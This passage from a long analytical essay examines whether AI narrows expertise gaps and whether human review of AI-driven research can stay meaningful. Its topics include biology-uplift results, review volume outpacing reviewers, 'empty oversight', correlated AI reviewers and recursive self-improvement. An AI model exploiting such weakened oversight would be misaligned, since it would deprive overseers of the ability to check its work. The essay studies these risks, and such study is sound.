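Most such studies compare people who already do the same job. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, instead recruited 1,174 Argentine adults with different levels of education and asked them to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. With AI, the gap was 0.139, about three-quarters smaller. When participants then answered questions about the problem without AI, the less educated people who had used it earlier did somewhat better than those who had not, but still scored 0.2 standard deviations below the more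 educated people who had used it. The task required no specialised knowledge, so the experiment is better evidence on whether AI can make up for schooling than on whether it can make someone an expert.

AI helps weaker users in some studies and harms them in others. *Verified, not generated* (2026) proposes that they catch up when the AI supplies expertise they lack or does something it reliably does well, and fall behind when they must decide which of its output to accept. Cruces and colleagues report that open-ended business advice from an AI assistant had no significant average effect on revenue or profit among entrepreneurs in Kenya, because the stronger businesses gained while the weaker ones lost. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports that novices who were skilled at drawing answers out of AI gained a good deal, and other novices much less. These results suggest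 that people who can get an answer from AI can't always judge it, but that they often don't need to if the answers are good enough.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Laboratory work is a harder test than customer support, and closer to research. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and 76 to have only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received some training in safety and in using language models, but none in the laboratory techniques.

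Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, which was not a statistically significant difference. At growing cells, 69% of AI users succeeded compared with 55% of the others, but this difference narrowly missed significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

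The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core sequence, but so few did that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence that these models did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it is only weak evidence that they gave no useful help. AI users tended to get further through the steps of each task.

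The participants' records suggest that judging the models' answers was part of the difficulty. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users submitted their first orders for materials sooner than the others, but were about as likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. They also note that newer AI systems built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing sequences. Novices using those systems might do better without getting better at judging the answers.

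### Expertise on a subscription

A nurse who has learned to diagnose an illness can still do so after changing jobs. If she relies on an AI company's system instead, the company can withdraw it, raise the price or change the advice it gives. The company also decides which expertise to share. The biology novices, for instance, used models without the usual safety filters, which may exist for good reasons but which ordinary customers cannot switch off.

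Companies can also influence advice in ways that are hard to see. Page accepts that adjustments developers make after a model's main training can affect its political slant. Advertising gives companies another reason to shape answers. According to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would soon test ads in the free version of ChatGPT, and Microsoft and Google already had them in some of their AI products.

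The usual reply to worries about concentration is that customers can go elsewhere. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* describes AI markets as generally highly competitive, although it is arguing against tougher enforcement of competition law. In the *Minnesota Law Review*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the industry is highly innovative despite having few companies, and that a little market power might even be good. Observer's *The Next A.I. Power Class Won't Build the Models* (2026) reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of capability fell about 280-fold in roughly two years. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, and a company cannot take back a copy that someone runs on their own computer.

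Cheap AI could matter most to people who now have no expert to turn to. In a Bloomberg column that calls for cheaper rather than cleverer AI, Gautam Mukunda notes that almost 50 million Americans go to court each year without a lawyer. Lawyers are available at $2,000 an hour and at $100, but not at $10. He cites a study in Mexico in which small businesses with access to subsidised consultants increased employment by 50%. Those consultants were human, however, and the AI advice in Kenya had no such effect on average.

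Competition and falling prices are a good answer to worries about cost and withdrawn access when an older model is good enough. A tenant can probably use last year's model to write a letter to a landlord. But lower prices and competition help less if the landlord has a better model, because the tenant's chances then depend on the difference between the two models. We can't infer that difference from a 280-fold fall in the price of a fixed capability.

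Competition gives the least protection against biased advice, because customers can leave a company only over faults they notice. They will notice a higher price, but may never learn that a chatbot steered them towards a sponsor's product. They could compare answers from several companies, although models trained on similar data may share the same errors. Specialists could test the systems for the public, as long as they can still recognise a bad answer themselves.

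## The case that human judgement keeps a lasting role in research

AI may overtake specialists at judging research as well as doing it. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that AI will eventually far surpass people on every measure of performance, and proposes that people and AI improve together before then.

There are at least five arguments that people will keep a role in research. Some assume that AI will stay worse than people at something. A harder test is whether an argument still works if AI becomes better than people at every research task, from designing an experiment to reviewing it.

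### Checking can be easier than producing

Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make 8,051 may take 22 failed tries before reaching 83, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. This gap grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 a team of computer scientists factored a 250-digit number called RSA-250, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. A laptop can multiply the two factors in far less than a second.

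Proofs are similar. Mathematicians may need centuries to find one, but a reader only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier steps. A program such as Lean can do this if the proof is written in the program's formal language.

The effort needed to check an answer depends on the answer, not on who found it. A person with a pencil could check a factorisation by an AI far cleverer than any mathematician. The argument therefore holds even if AI surpasses people, for any result that comes with a short and complete check. AI would do the checking faster, but people would not have to trust it because they could do the checking themselves.

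Much of science has no such check. Suppose an AI system reports that taking a drug for ten years prevents dementia. A reviewer can redo the statistics in an afternoon and inspect some patients' records, but repeating the trial would take another ten years. AI can also make predictions much faster than anyone can test them. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Pushmeet Kohli, 2026) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 380,000 stable new materials. Chemists still have to make and test the promising ones, and a laboratory that tested one a day would need more than a thousand years to test all 380,000.

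Flaws in the design of a study are harder to catch, because the conclusion can be wrong even when every calculation is correct. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting a diagnosis that a doctor had already made. Finding this flaw took someone who knew how doctors treat sepsis and thought to ask when each piece of information would be available.

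An AI system that designed studies better than any person might also make mistakes too subtle for any person to notice. The argument that people can easily check an AI's work does not hold for such mistakes.

### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

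A decision about a new drug shows how this works. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the drug causes liver failure. Let *H* be the harm done by approving it if it does, and *B* the benefit lost by rejecting it if it doesn't. Approval does less expected harm than rejection when

p × H < (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p < B / (B + H).

Suppose that *p* is 5%. If the drug treats mild headaches, a regulator might judge *H* to be 99 times as large as *B*. The highest acceptable risk is then 1%, so the regulator should reject the drug. If it treats a fatal disease that has no other treatment, the regulator might judge *H* and *B* to be equal. The highest acceptable risk is then 50%, so the regulator should approve the drug on the same evidence.

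The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists can simply report the probability of a hypothesis and leave the decision to others. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is. In 2000, Heather Douglas made the more practical point that scientists make uncertain choices long before they have a probability to report. Her main example was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Experts who examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who treats borderline slides as cancer rather than as harmless will miss fewer real dangers but raise more false alarms, and that choice affects the probability that scientists later report.

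A sufficiently capable AI could estimate *p* better than any committee, but that estimate would not determine how many patients should go without a treatment to prevent one case of liver failure. The AI might also predict what most people would choose, but that would not give anyone the right to choose for them.

Rudner's argument therefore passes the harder test, but it supports a smaller role for scientists than it may appear to. Setting the ratio of *H* to *B* takes no knowledge of pharmacology, so patients or elected officials could do it and leave the rest to AI. Douglas's argument supports a larger role for experts, because only someone who understands a technical choice can see that it favours one kind of mistake. If AI made thousands of these choices, people would have to examine them or rely on AI to point out the important ones.

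People also leave many of their values and assumptions unstated. Kohli reports that AI agents tend to find solutions that violate scientists' unwritten assumptions. He thinks scientists are changing from "the solvers of puzzles to the architects of questions". Kohli is a vice president of Google DeepMind, which builds such agents, so he has an interest in predicting a future that scientists would welcome. He also warns that people who depend on systems they don't fully understand may not scrutinize the answers enough.

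### Skills that nobody has written down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Cyclists, for example, keep their balance without being able to state the rule they follow. Polanyi thought scientists use similar tacit knowledge when they recognise a good problem or interpret an X-ray.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British physicists who were trying to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had announced in 1970. Nobody succeeded using only published papers; everyone who did had been in contact with people who had a working laser, and even contact was sometimes not enough. Collins later described a Moscow group's measurements of sapphire crystals, which Western physicists failed to match for about 20 years, until members of the Moscow group worked alongside physicists in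 Glasgow.

AI threatens some kinds of tacit knowledge more than others. Collins pointed out that people could write some of it down but haven't, perhaps because they don't realise that others need it. Cameras and instrument logs can record the steps that a published paper leaves out. Other skills are physical, and a robot might learn them by practice, as people do, without anyone stating a rule. Sometimes the robot won't need the skill, because a machine that dispenses exactly the same volume every time doesn't need a steady hand.

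Collins thought the tacit knowledge hardest for a machine to learn was the kind people pick up by living in a society. For example, a cyclist knows when it is safe to push into traffic in a particular city, and a physicist knows which odd results colleagues will dismiss. Language models have learned a surprising amount of this from text, but they may still miss what scientists say only in informal conversation, unless someone records it.

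Tacit knowledge is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon be better than people at every research task. But if AI does become better at all of them, tacit knowledge would not preserve a role for human judgement, because AI would have either acquired that knowledge or learned to do without it.

### A slow world

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, argue that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, or unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each organisation, which takes time. They expect AI to transform society over decades, however fast the underlying methods improve. Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power made little difference to productivity statistics. Factories gained substantially only after their owners redesigned them around production lines and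 changed how they organised and trained workers.

Research can be slow when it requires testing in the real world. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn from crashes. Finding out whether a drug or an economic policy works often means experimenting on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let such experiments increase rapidly for the sake of AI.

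They predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. For control, they prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, and systems whose actions people can reverse. They warn that a person who has to approve every action either becomes a "rubber stamp" or loses out to a less careful competitor. They expect companies to want control anyway, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be profitable.

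Part of this argument holds even if AI designs the trial, because a drug that takes five years to show its effects will still take five years. But a slow trial doesn't need a human in charge, since an AI system can wait for the results too. Human supervisors are useful only if they can improve on what AI would do alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people can't do this in chess, where a human working with a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. If research were like chess, human supervisors would have little to contribute, however long the experiments took. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to their inference that AI is continuous with earlier technologies because its effects are gradual.

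In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the argument would hold even if AI could improve itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. By July 2026, Narayanan was more cautious. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. He said he took the possibility seriously but was not very worried about it, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

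Narayanan went further in a note about a chart Anthropic had published on the automation of its own research. He predicted that AI would take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He welcomed this human bottleneck as a way for people to stay in control. But he thought that full self-improvement, without people involved, could remove it, and he suggested regulating that process directly. In 2025 he and Kapoor had expected people to stay involved mainly because of market forces.

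AI research is the field least likely to be slowed by the outside world, because so many of its experiments run on computers. *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, quotes a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, which found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, but with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sceptics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* also point to Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computing power. If METR is right, institutions outside the laboratory have not stopped progress there from speeding up. But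 the finding concerns well-specified tasks, which are the ones Narayanan expects people to hand over.

### Do experts get more out of AI?

Software engineering gives an early indication of which work people keep. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan divided most cognitive work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, which includes testing it and answering for it. He said that AI now writes most code, but the number of employed software engineers is still growing because deciding and delivering have expanded to fill the time saved.

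Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked for this division of labour in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The sessions involved about 235,000 people and took place between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The paper's first author, Zoë Hitzig, also co-wrote the model in which AI moves know-how out of experts' heads.

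The researchers had Claude read each transcript and rate the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale. Claude considered how precisely users gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected it more often than it corrected them. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules an accounting script had to enforce. A session counted as a "verified success" if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. The researchers then compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad occupational group.

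| Outcome | Novices | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. Knowing how to program mattered less. People in software occupations had verified successes in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for everyone else.

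Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcripts, so its ratings may exaggerate the effect of expertise. For example, a user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and the session is also more likely to contain a passing test, which counts as evidence of success. Someone who steers a session well may look like an expert because the session is going well. Other differences between users could also explain the results, and Anthropic did not observe whether anyone later used the code. The study excluded non-interactive use, in which people are probably least involved.

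Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code to skilled workers and their employers, who would like to hear that skilled users get more out of it. The finding is still plausible and comes with its main limits stated, but an independent group should repeat the study with people rating the expertise.

Even if the study's findings are accurate, they support only a modest claim about research. Most sessions were about software, and users with a working knowledge of their subject did nearly as well as those with deep mastery. The study also describes AI as it was in early 2026, so it can't show whether expertise would help people direct a system better than them at everything.

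### Someone to answer for the decision

Mounk's blunt version of the last argument is that a company needs somebody it can fire or blame if a system fails badly. The journal *Nature* applied similar reasoning in January 2023, when it said it would not accept a language model as an author, because authors are accountable for their work and a model can't be. Some American bills would also require a human to be the "final" decision-maker, according to Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*.

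In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias warned of a "responsibility gap". If a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict what it does, so it may be unfair to blame them. Blaming the machine achieves nothing. Keeping a person in charge of decisions looks like a way to close the gap.

The law has other ways to deal with harm, however. Companies pay damages although they are not people, and a legislature could make the owner of an AI system pay for any harm it caused. Victims' compensation would then depend on whether the owner had money or insurance, not on whether an expert had approved the research. Mounk suggested that companies built around AI from the start might also organise responsibility quite differently from today's companies. But personal responsibility does more than compensate victims. It gives a scientist who could face disgrace or prison a reason to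 be careful, and it lets the people she has harmed demand an explanation from her. It is unclear whether an AI system could have anything comparable to lose.

This argument passes the harder test because it doesn't require the responsible person to be better than AI at anything. Ministers already answer for departments whose work they couldn't do themselves. But it is fair to blame someone only if they could have known about the problem and stopped it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A scientist who signed off on AI research she couldn't understand would be in this position. The need for someone to answer for the research is therefore a reason to keep scientists able to understand it, since having them sign it off isn't enough.

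### What depends on AI's present limits

The value of tacit skill and experts' advantage with Claude Code both depend on what AI can't yet do, so either could disappear. Anthropic says that if expertise begins to matter less over time, this would suggest that its models are supplying the judgement that users now bring. Even if AI improves, biology will still set the length of a drug trial, but people will be useful supervisors only as long as they can improve on the AI's decisions.

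Value judgements and responsibility would outlast those limits, because they concern who has the right to decide and who has to answer for the decision. People could also still do simple checks, such as confirming that 83 × 97 is 8,051. But a regulator could set every threshold and sign every approval without employing anyone able to tell whether the AI had estimated *p* correctly. People would then still have authority over research, but they could check only the results that are easy to verify.

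## The case that expert review will become a formality

Keeping a scientist in charge of AI-driven research does not guarantee that she checks it. She may have too many results to read or too little practice to judge them, and either way her approval would look the same as if she had checked them. Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models existed.

### The operator who only watches

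In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave an operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. The operator then loses the practice needed to take over. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting. After watching for long enough, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong.

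Operators also forget what they know about the plant if they don't use it. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, because people learn how a process behaves mainly by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would never acquire.

Watching is also hard in itself, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for the operator to know which decisions to reject.

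Speed is part of the operator's trouble, whereas a scientist can usually put a result aside and come back to it next week. But her skills can fade as the operator's do, and AI agents have given her more to follow. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), someone who approves an agent's actions has to judge each one as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's plan, sources and earlier steps.

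Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because operators so rarely intervene. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly claims that better AI systems can weaken oversight by leaving reviewers with less first-hand command of the work.

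Science can become more reliable even as expert oversight weakens. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in 10% of its results and a reviewer catches 70% of those errors, leaving uncaught errors in 3% of results. If a better system makes serious errors in 1% of results and a reviewer who is out of practice catches only 10% of them, uncaught errors fall to 0.9% of results. But that reviewer would give little protection against a company that wanted to falsify a result.

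### More results than anyone can review

Reviewers could also run out of time, even if they keep all their skill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

Suppose that a laboratory's reviewers can properly check 120 results a month, and that output starts at 100 a month and doubles every six months. After *t* months, the share of new results that they cannot review is

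1 − 120 / (100 × 2^(t/6)),

once output has passed 120. This happens in less than two months.

| Months from the start | New results per month | Share left unreviewed | Time for each result if reviewers look at all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | A full review |
| 6 | 200 | 40% | 60% of a full review |
| 12 | 400 | 70% | 30% |
| 18 | 800 | 85% | 15% |
| 24 | 1,600 | 92.5% | 7.5% |

Doubling the number of reviewers would delay the problem by only six months. The last column is more worrying, because a laboratory that chose this option could truthfully report that a person had reviewed every result.

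Something similar may be happening in software. Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. Throughout, another person formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI use. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier rate on those changes, and to 36% on changes with signs of AI use.

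The amount of code has nearly tripled, and comments per line have fallen to a little over a third of their earlier level, which is roughly what would happen if the total amount of reviewing stayed fixed. However, the two figures come from different calculations, and comments are a crude measure of attention. A reviewer may read carefully and have no comments, and automated tools may now catch small mistakes that people used to point out.

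People can also stay busy with AI-driven work without checking how it is done. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes users of AI agents who kept writing prompts, approving actions and asking for fixes, but looked only at whether the final result worked. One scrolled through YouTube while the agent ran. Users sometimes chose not to check, and at other times stopped checking without noticing.

### Judging work one has never done

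Hiring more reviewers helps only if they can recognise a mistake. In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, the sociologist Yongjun Zhang (2026) doubts that people who have never done a task can tell whether an AI has done it correctly. "Vibe researching" is his name for describing a study to AI agents and leaving them to carry it out. He discusses a set of 26 tools for Claude Code that covers social science research from the first idea to a simulated peer review.

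One of his examples is a statistical method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a state raises its minimum wage, and employment there grows by 4% while employment in a neighbouring state grows by 3%. Researchers who use this method attribute the extra percentage point to the new wage, assuming that the two states would otherwise have grown at the same rate. If employment in the first state had already been growing faster for years, they are wrong even though the software made no mistake. Someone who has worked through such a case will probably check the earlier years, but someone who has only asked an AI for the analysis may not know to check them.

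Zhang overstates his case when he writes that "verification requires the same expertise as production". Anyone who can multiply can check the factors of 8,051, and even a study of the minimum wage takes more skill to carry out than to criticise. His argument is stronger as a warning about training. Doctoral students largely learn how methods fail by running regressions, coding interviews and reviewing literature, and AI can now do this work for them. He wants universities to teach methods as a basis for evaluating research, and researchers to keep practising the tasks they delegate, much as Bainbridge wanted operators to spend time at the controls.

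Learning while the AI works may be slow. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), seven sessions ended with the participant understanding the work, and five of those participants were experts. Those sessions averaged only 23% for completeness. One novice asked good questions about a statistical concept but couldn't recall the specifics afterwards. Seven sessions are too few to measure how much learning slows the work, but a reviewer facing the backlog in the table would have little time to learn.

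### Errors that later work inherits

An unread result does little damage until somebody relies on it. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses the term "verification debt" for the checking that still has to happen before anyone can rely on a claim. If an AI suggests that a certain protein causes a disease, a laboratory takes on this debt only when it designs an experiment around the suggestion without checking it first.

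The debt can grow quickly because results depend on each other. Suppose each unchecked result has a 95% chance of being right, and a conclusion depends on ten of them. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 20 results, it is about 36%. Correcting an early mistake also becomes harder as more work depends on it. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 as an example of research being produced faster than it is checked.

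But later work can also reveal a mistake. If the protein doesn't cause the disease, experiments that assume it does should start to fail, and somebody may trace the failures back to that assumption. This is less likely when scientists can easily explain a failure away, or when the AI systems doing the later work have learned to treat the claim as established.

Celik and Al-Hashimi accept that checking everything would stop research. They propose a map of each research programme that shows which claims rest on which sources, assumptions and tests. Before an important decision, an accountable person would have to check the claims behind it or openly accept that some remain unchecked. This would direct limited attention to the results that matter most. However, this sign-off could become a formality too. They acknowledge that a check recorded as done may have been superficial, and they have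 not yet tested whether their maps help.

### How much understanding is enough

If nobody can understand everything, supervisors need some idea of how much they must understand. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, call this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person above it can find faults in a plausible-sounding answer, rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Lin and colleagues think strength in one of these abilities cannot make up for weakness in another. A programmer needn't memorise a language's syntax, but has to know what the program assumes and how it can fail.

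They call the situation below the threshold "empty oversight", in which people approve decisions they couldn't correct. They expect the collapse to be abrupt, because AI makes up for the missing understanding until something unusual happens.

Lin and colleagues suggest testing people without AI assistance, for example by counting how many deliberate errors a doctor catches in a patient's chart. But they don't give a threshold for any occupation or any data showing that oversight collapses abruptly. To show that, researchers would have to test people with different levels of understanding and find a point below which they suddenly catch far fewer errors. If performance declined steadily instead, someone would have to set the threshold by deciding how many missed errors to tolerate.

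An institution could still set a pass mark, as licensing authorities do for drivers. But testers can plant only the kinds of error they know about, and a pass mark may go out of date. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. The gap can widen when the work becomes riskier, even if its supervisors understand as much as before.

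*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a record in which a decision-maker rates their own grasp of each part of a safety argument. In one entry, the assessor understood only what role some claimed performance figures for the oversight controls played in the argument, even though the decision depended on those figures. The assessor was allowed to resolve the gap, defer to someone else with good reason, or not decide. This approach is more practical than looking for a universal threshold, but it relies on people knowing what they don't understand, and the assessor warned that a well-built argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

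### Illusions of understanding

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand the world better than they do, and describes three such illusions.

People have an illusion of explanatory depth when they believe they could explain something in more detail than they can. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a person who is surprised to find it hard to explain how a toilet works. Easy access to an explanation may strengthen the illusion, because people come to feel that they already know what they could look up.

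Scientists have an illusion of exploratory breadth when they think they are considering every reasonable hypothesis but are considering only those that suit their AI tools. For example, the online magazine Huxley mentions AI models that stand in for human subjects. Researchers who rely on them may lose interest in behaviour that the models can't reproduce. Scientists have an illusion of objectivity when they overlook that an AI system reflects the viewpoints of its training data and its makers. Messeri and Crockett fear that science will converge on a few methods and questions, and become more vulnerable to error.

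Their argument draws on about 100 papers, books and other works, according to HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*. It therefore shows how the illusions could arise rather than how many scientists have them. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports one measurement, in which participants' confidence in their ability to verify answers exceeded their accuracy by 32.2 percentage points on complex problems.

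In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, the psychologist Daniel Heck (2026) responds to the broader charge that scientists suffer from such illusions. He points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete and that scientists can treat them as provisional. He recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before they see the data. A supervisor of AI research could do something similar by writing down what she expects an experiment to show before the AI reports the result. If she is often wrong, she can use those errors to judge how well she understands the work.

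### Scientists have always trusted results they did not check

This may not seem new. Most of Hardwig's 99 physicists could not have checked each other's work, and peer review was never thorough. In a 2008 study by Sara Schroter and colleagues, reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* found on average fewer than three of the nine major errors the researchers had put into a paper. Statistical software replaced hand calculation decades ago, and social scientists who couldn't reproduce its arithmetic still do good research.

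Statistical software applies the same procedure every time, so a few experts can test it for everyone else. An AI agent may choose a different method and make a different mistake in each study, so testing it on one study reveals less about the next. The physicists could also rely on the colleague responsible for each part of the work, who understood it and had a reputation to lose. Trust in AI-driven research could be just as reasonable if the system had a good record on similar problems, but someone would first have to check enough of its results to establish that record.

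### Checking a sample

Reviewers don't need to read everything to establish a record. If a fraction *f* of results is faulty and reviewers check *n* at random, the chance that they find at least one faulty result is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Bodkin and colleagues use this calculation to plan comprehension audits, in which researchers would have to show an independent auditor that they understand their AI-assisted work. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in 20 would fail, a 99% chance takes 90 audits.

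The required sample size barely depends on how much the laboratory produces, so sampling answers the volume argument well when faults are common. It is much worse at finding a single dangerous result. In the twelfth month of the earlier example, reviewers who picked 120 of the 400 new results at random would have a 30% chance of picking the dangerous one. Sampling also doesn't help reviewers who can't recognise a fault.

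### AI that reviews AI

AI systems could review every result, and might do so better than people who are tired or out of practice. Suppose that 10% of results contain a serious error and that an AI reviewer catches 90% of errors. One reviewer leaves uncaught errors in 1% of results, and a second, equally accurate reviewer reduces this to 0.1% if it works independently. Now suppose that both reviewers miss the same half of the errors, perhaps because they learned from the same data, and that each independently catches 90% of the rest. One reviewer then leaves errors in 5.5% of results, two leave them in 5.05%, and adding more reviewers like them can't bring the figure below 5%.

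Like Goldman's second expert, an AI reviewer adds evidence only if it would have caught an error that the first system missed. If the reviewer is a copy of the first system, reads that system's explanation and consults the same sources, it will often repeat the same mistakes. A reviewer is more likely to add something if it starts from the raw data without seeing the conclusion, uses a different method, or was trained by a different developer on different data. A new experiment is better still, because its outcome doesn't depend on either system's conclusions.

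Celik and Al-Hashimi give the same warning about AI agents that share sources, methods or earlier outputs. They don't measure how often such agents make the same mistake, but others could by having several systems check the same flawed results. If two systems each miss 10% of the flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 1% of the flaws should get past both.

AI review could also help people use their time better. Suppose 40 of the 400 monthly results in the example are faulty. An AI reviewer that flags 90% of the faulty results and 10% of the sound ones would send 72 to people, who could check them all and still examine 48 of the others at random. The random checks matter because they may be the only way to find errors that the AI always misses. Six months later, however, the AI would flag 144 results a month, more than people could check.

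Bodkin and colleagues reject AI review as a substitute for human understanding until someone has shown that it is adequate. Schroter's results suggest that human review might not meet that standard either, so it would be fairer to compare how many errors each lets through. But even if AI review were more accurate, it would still matter who controlled it, because a company that owned both the research system and the reviewing system could alter both.

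## Whether mathematicians can check AI-written proofs

Mathematicians can check a proof with a program that no AI laboratory owns, so they don't have to rely on an AI company to review its own research. They also don't have to wait years for a trial or repeat an experiment. AI-driven research is therefore easiest for experts to check in mathematics, and if they fail there, they will probably fail in other fields.

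In February 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and acknowledged that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Nine months later, a group of mathematicians and programmers certified an AI-written proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics. They did so the day after its release, although the proof was far too long for any of them to have read.

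### How a proof assistant works

A formal proof spells out every step from the axioms of mathematics, so that a computer can check each one. A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking such proofs. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Anyone can inspect its code.

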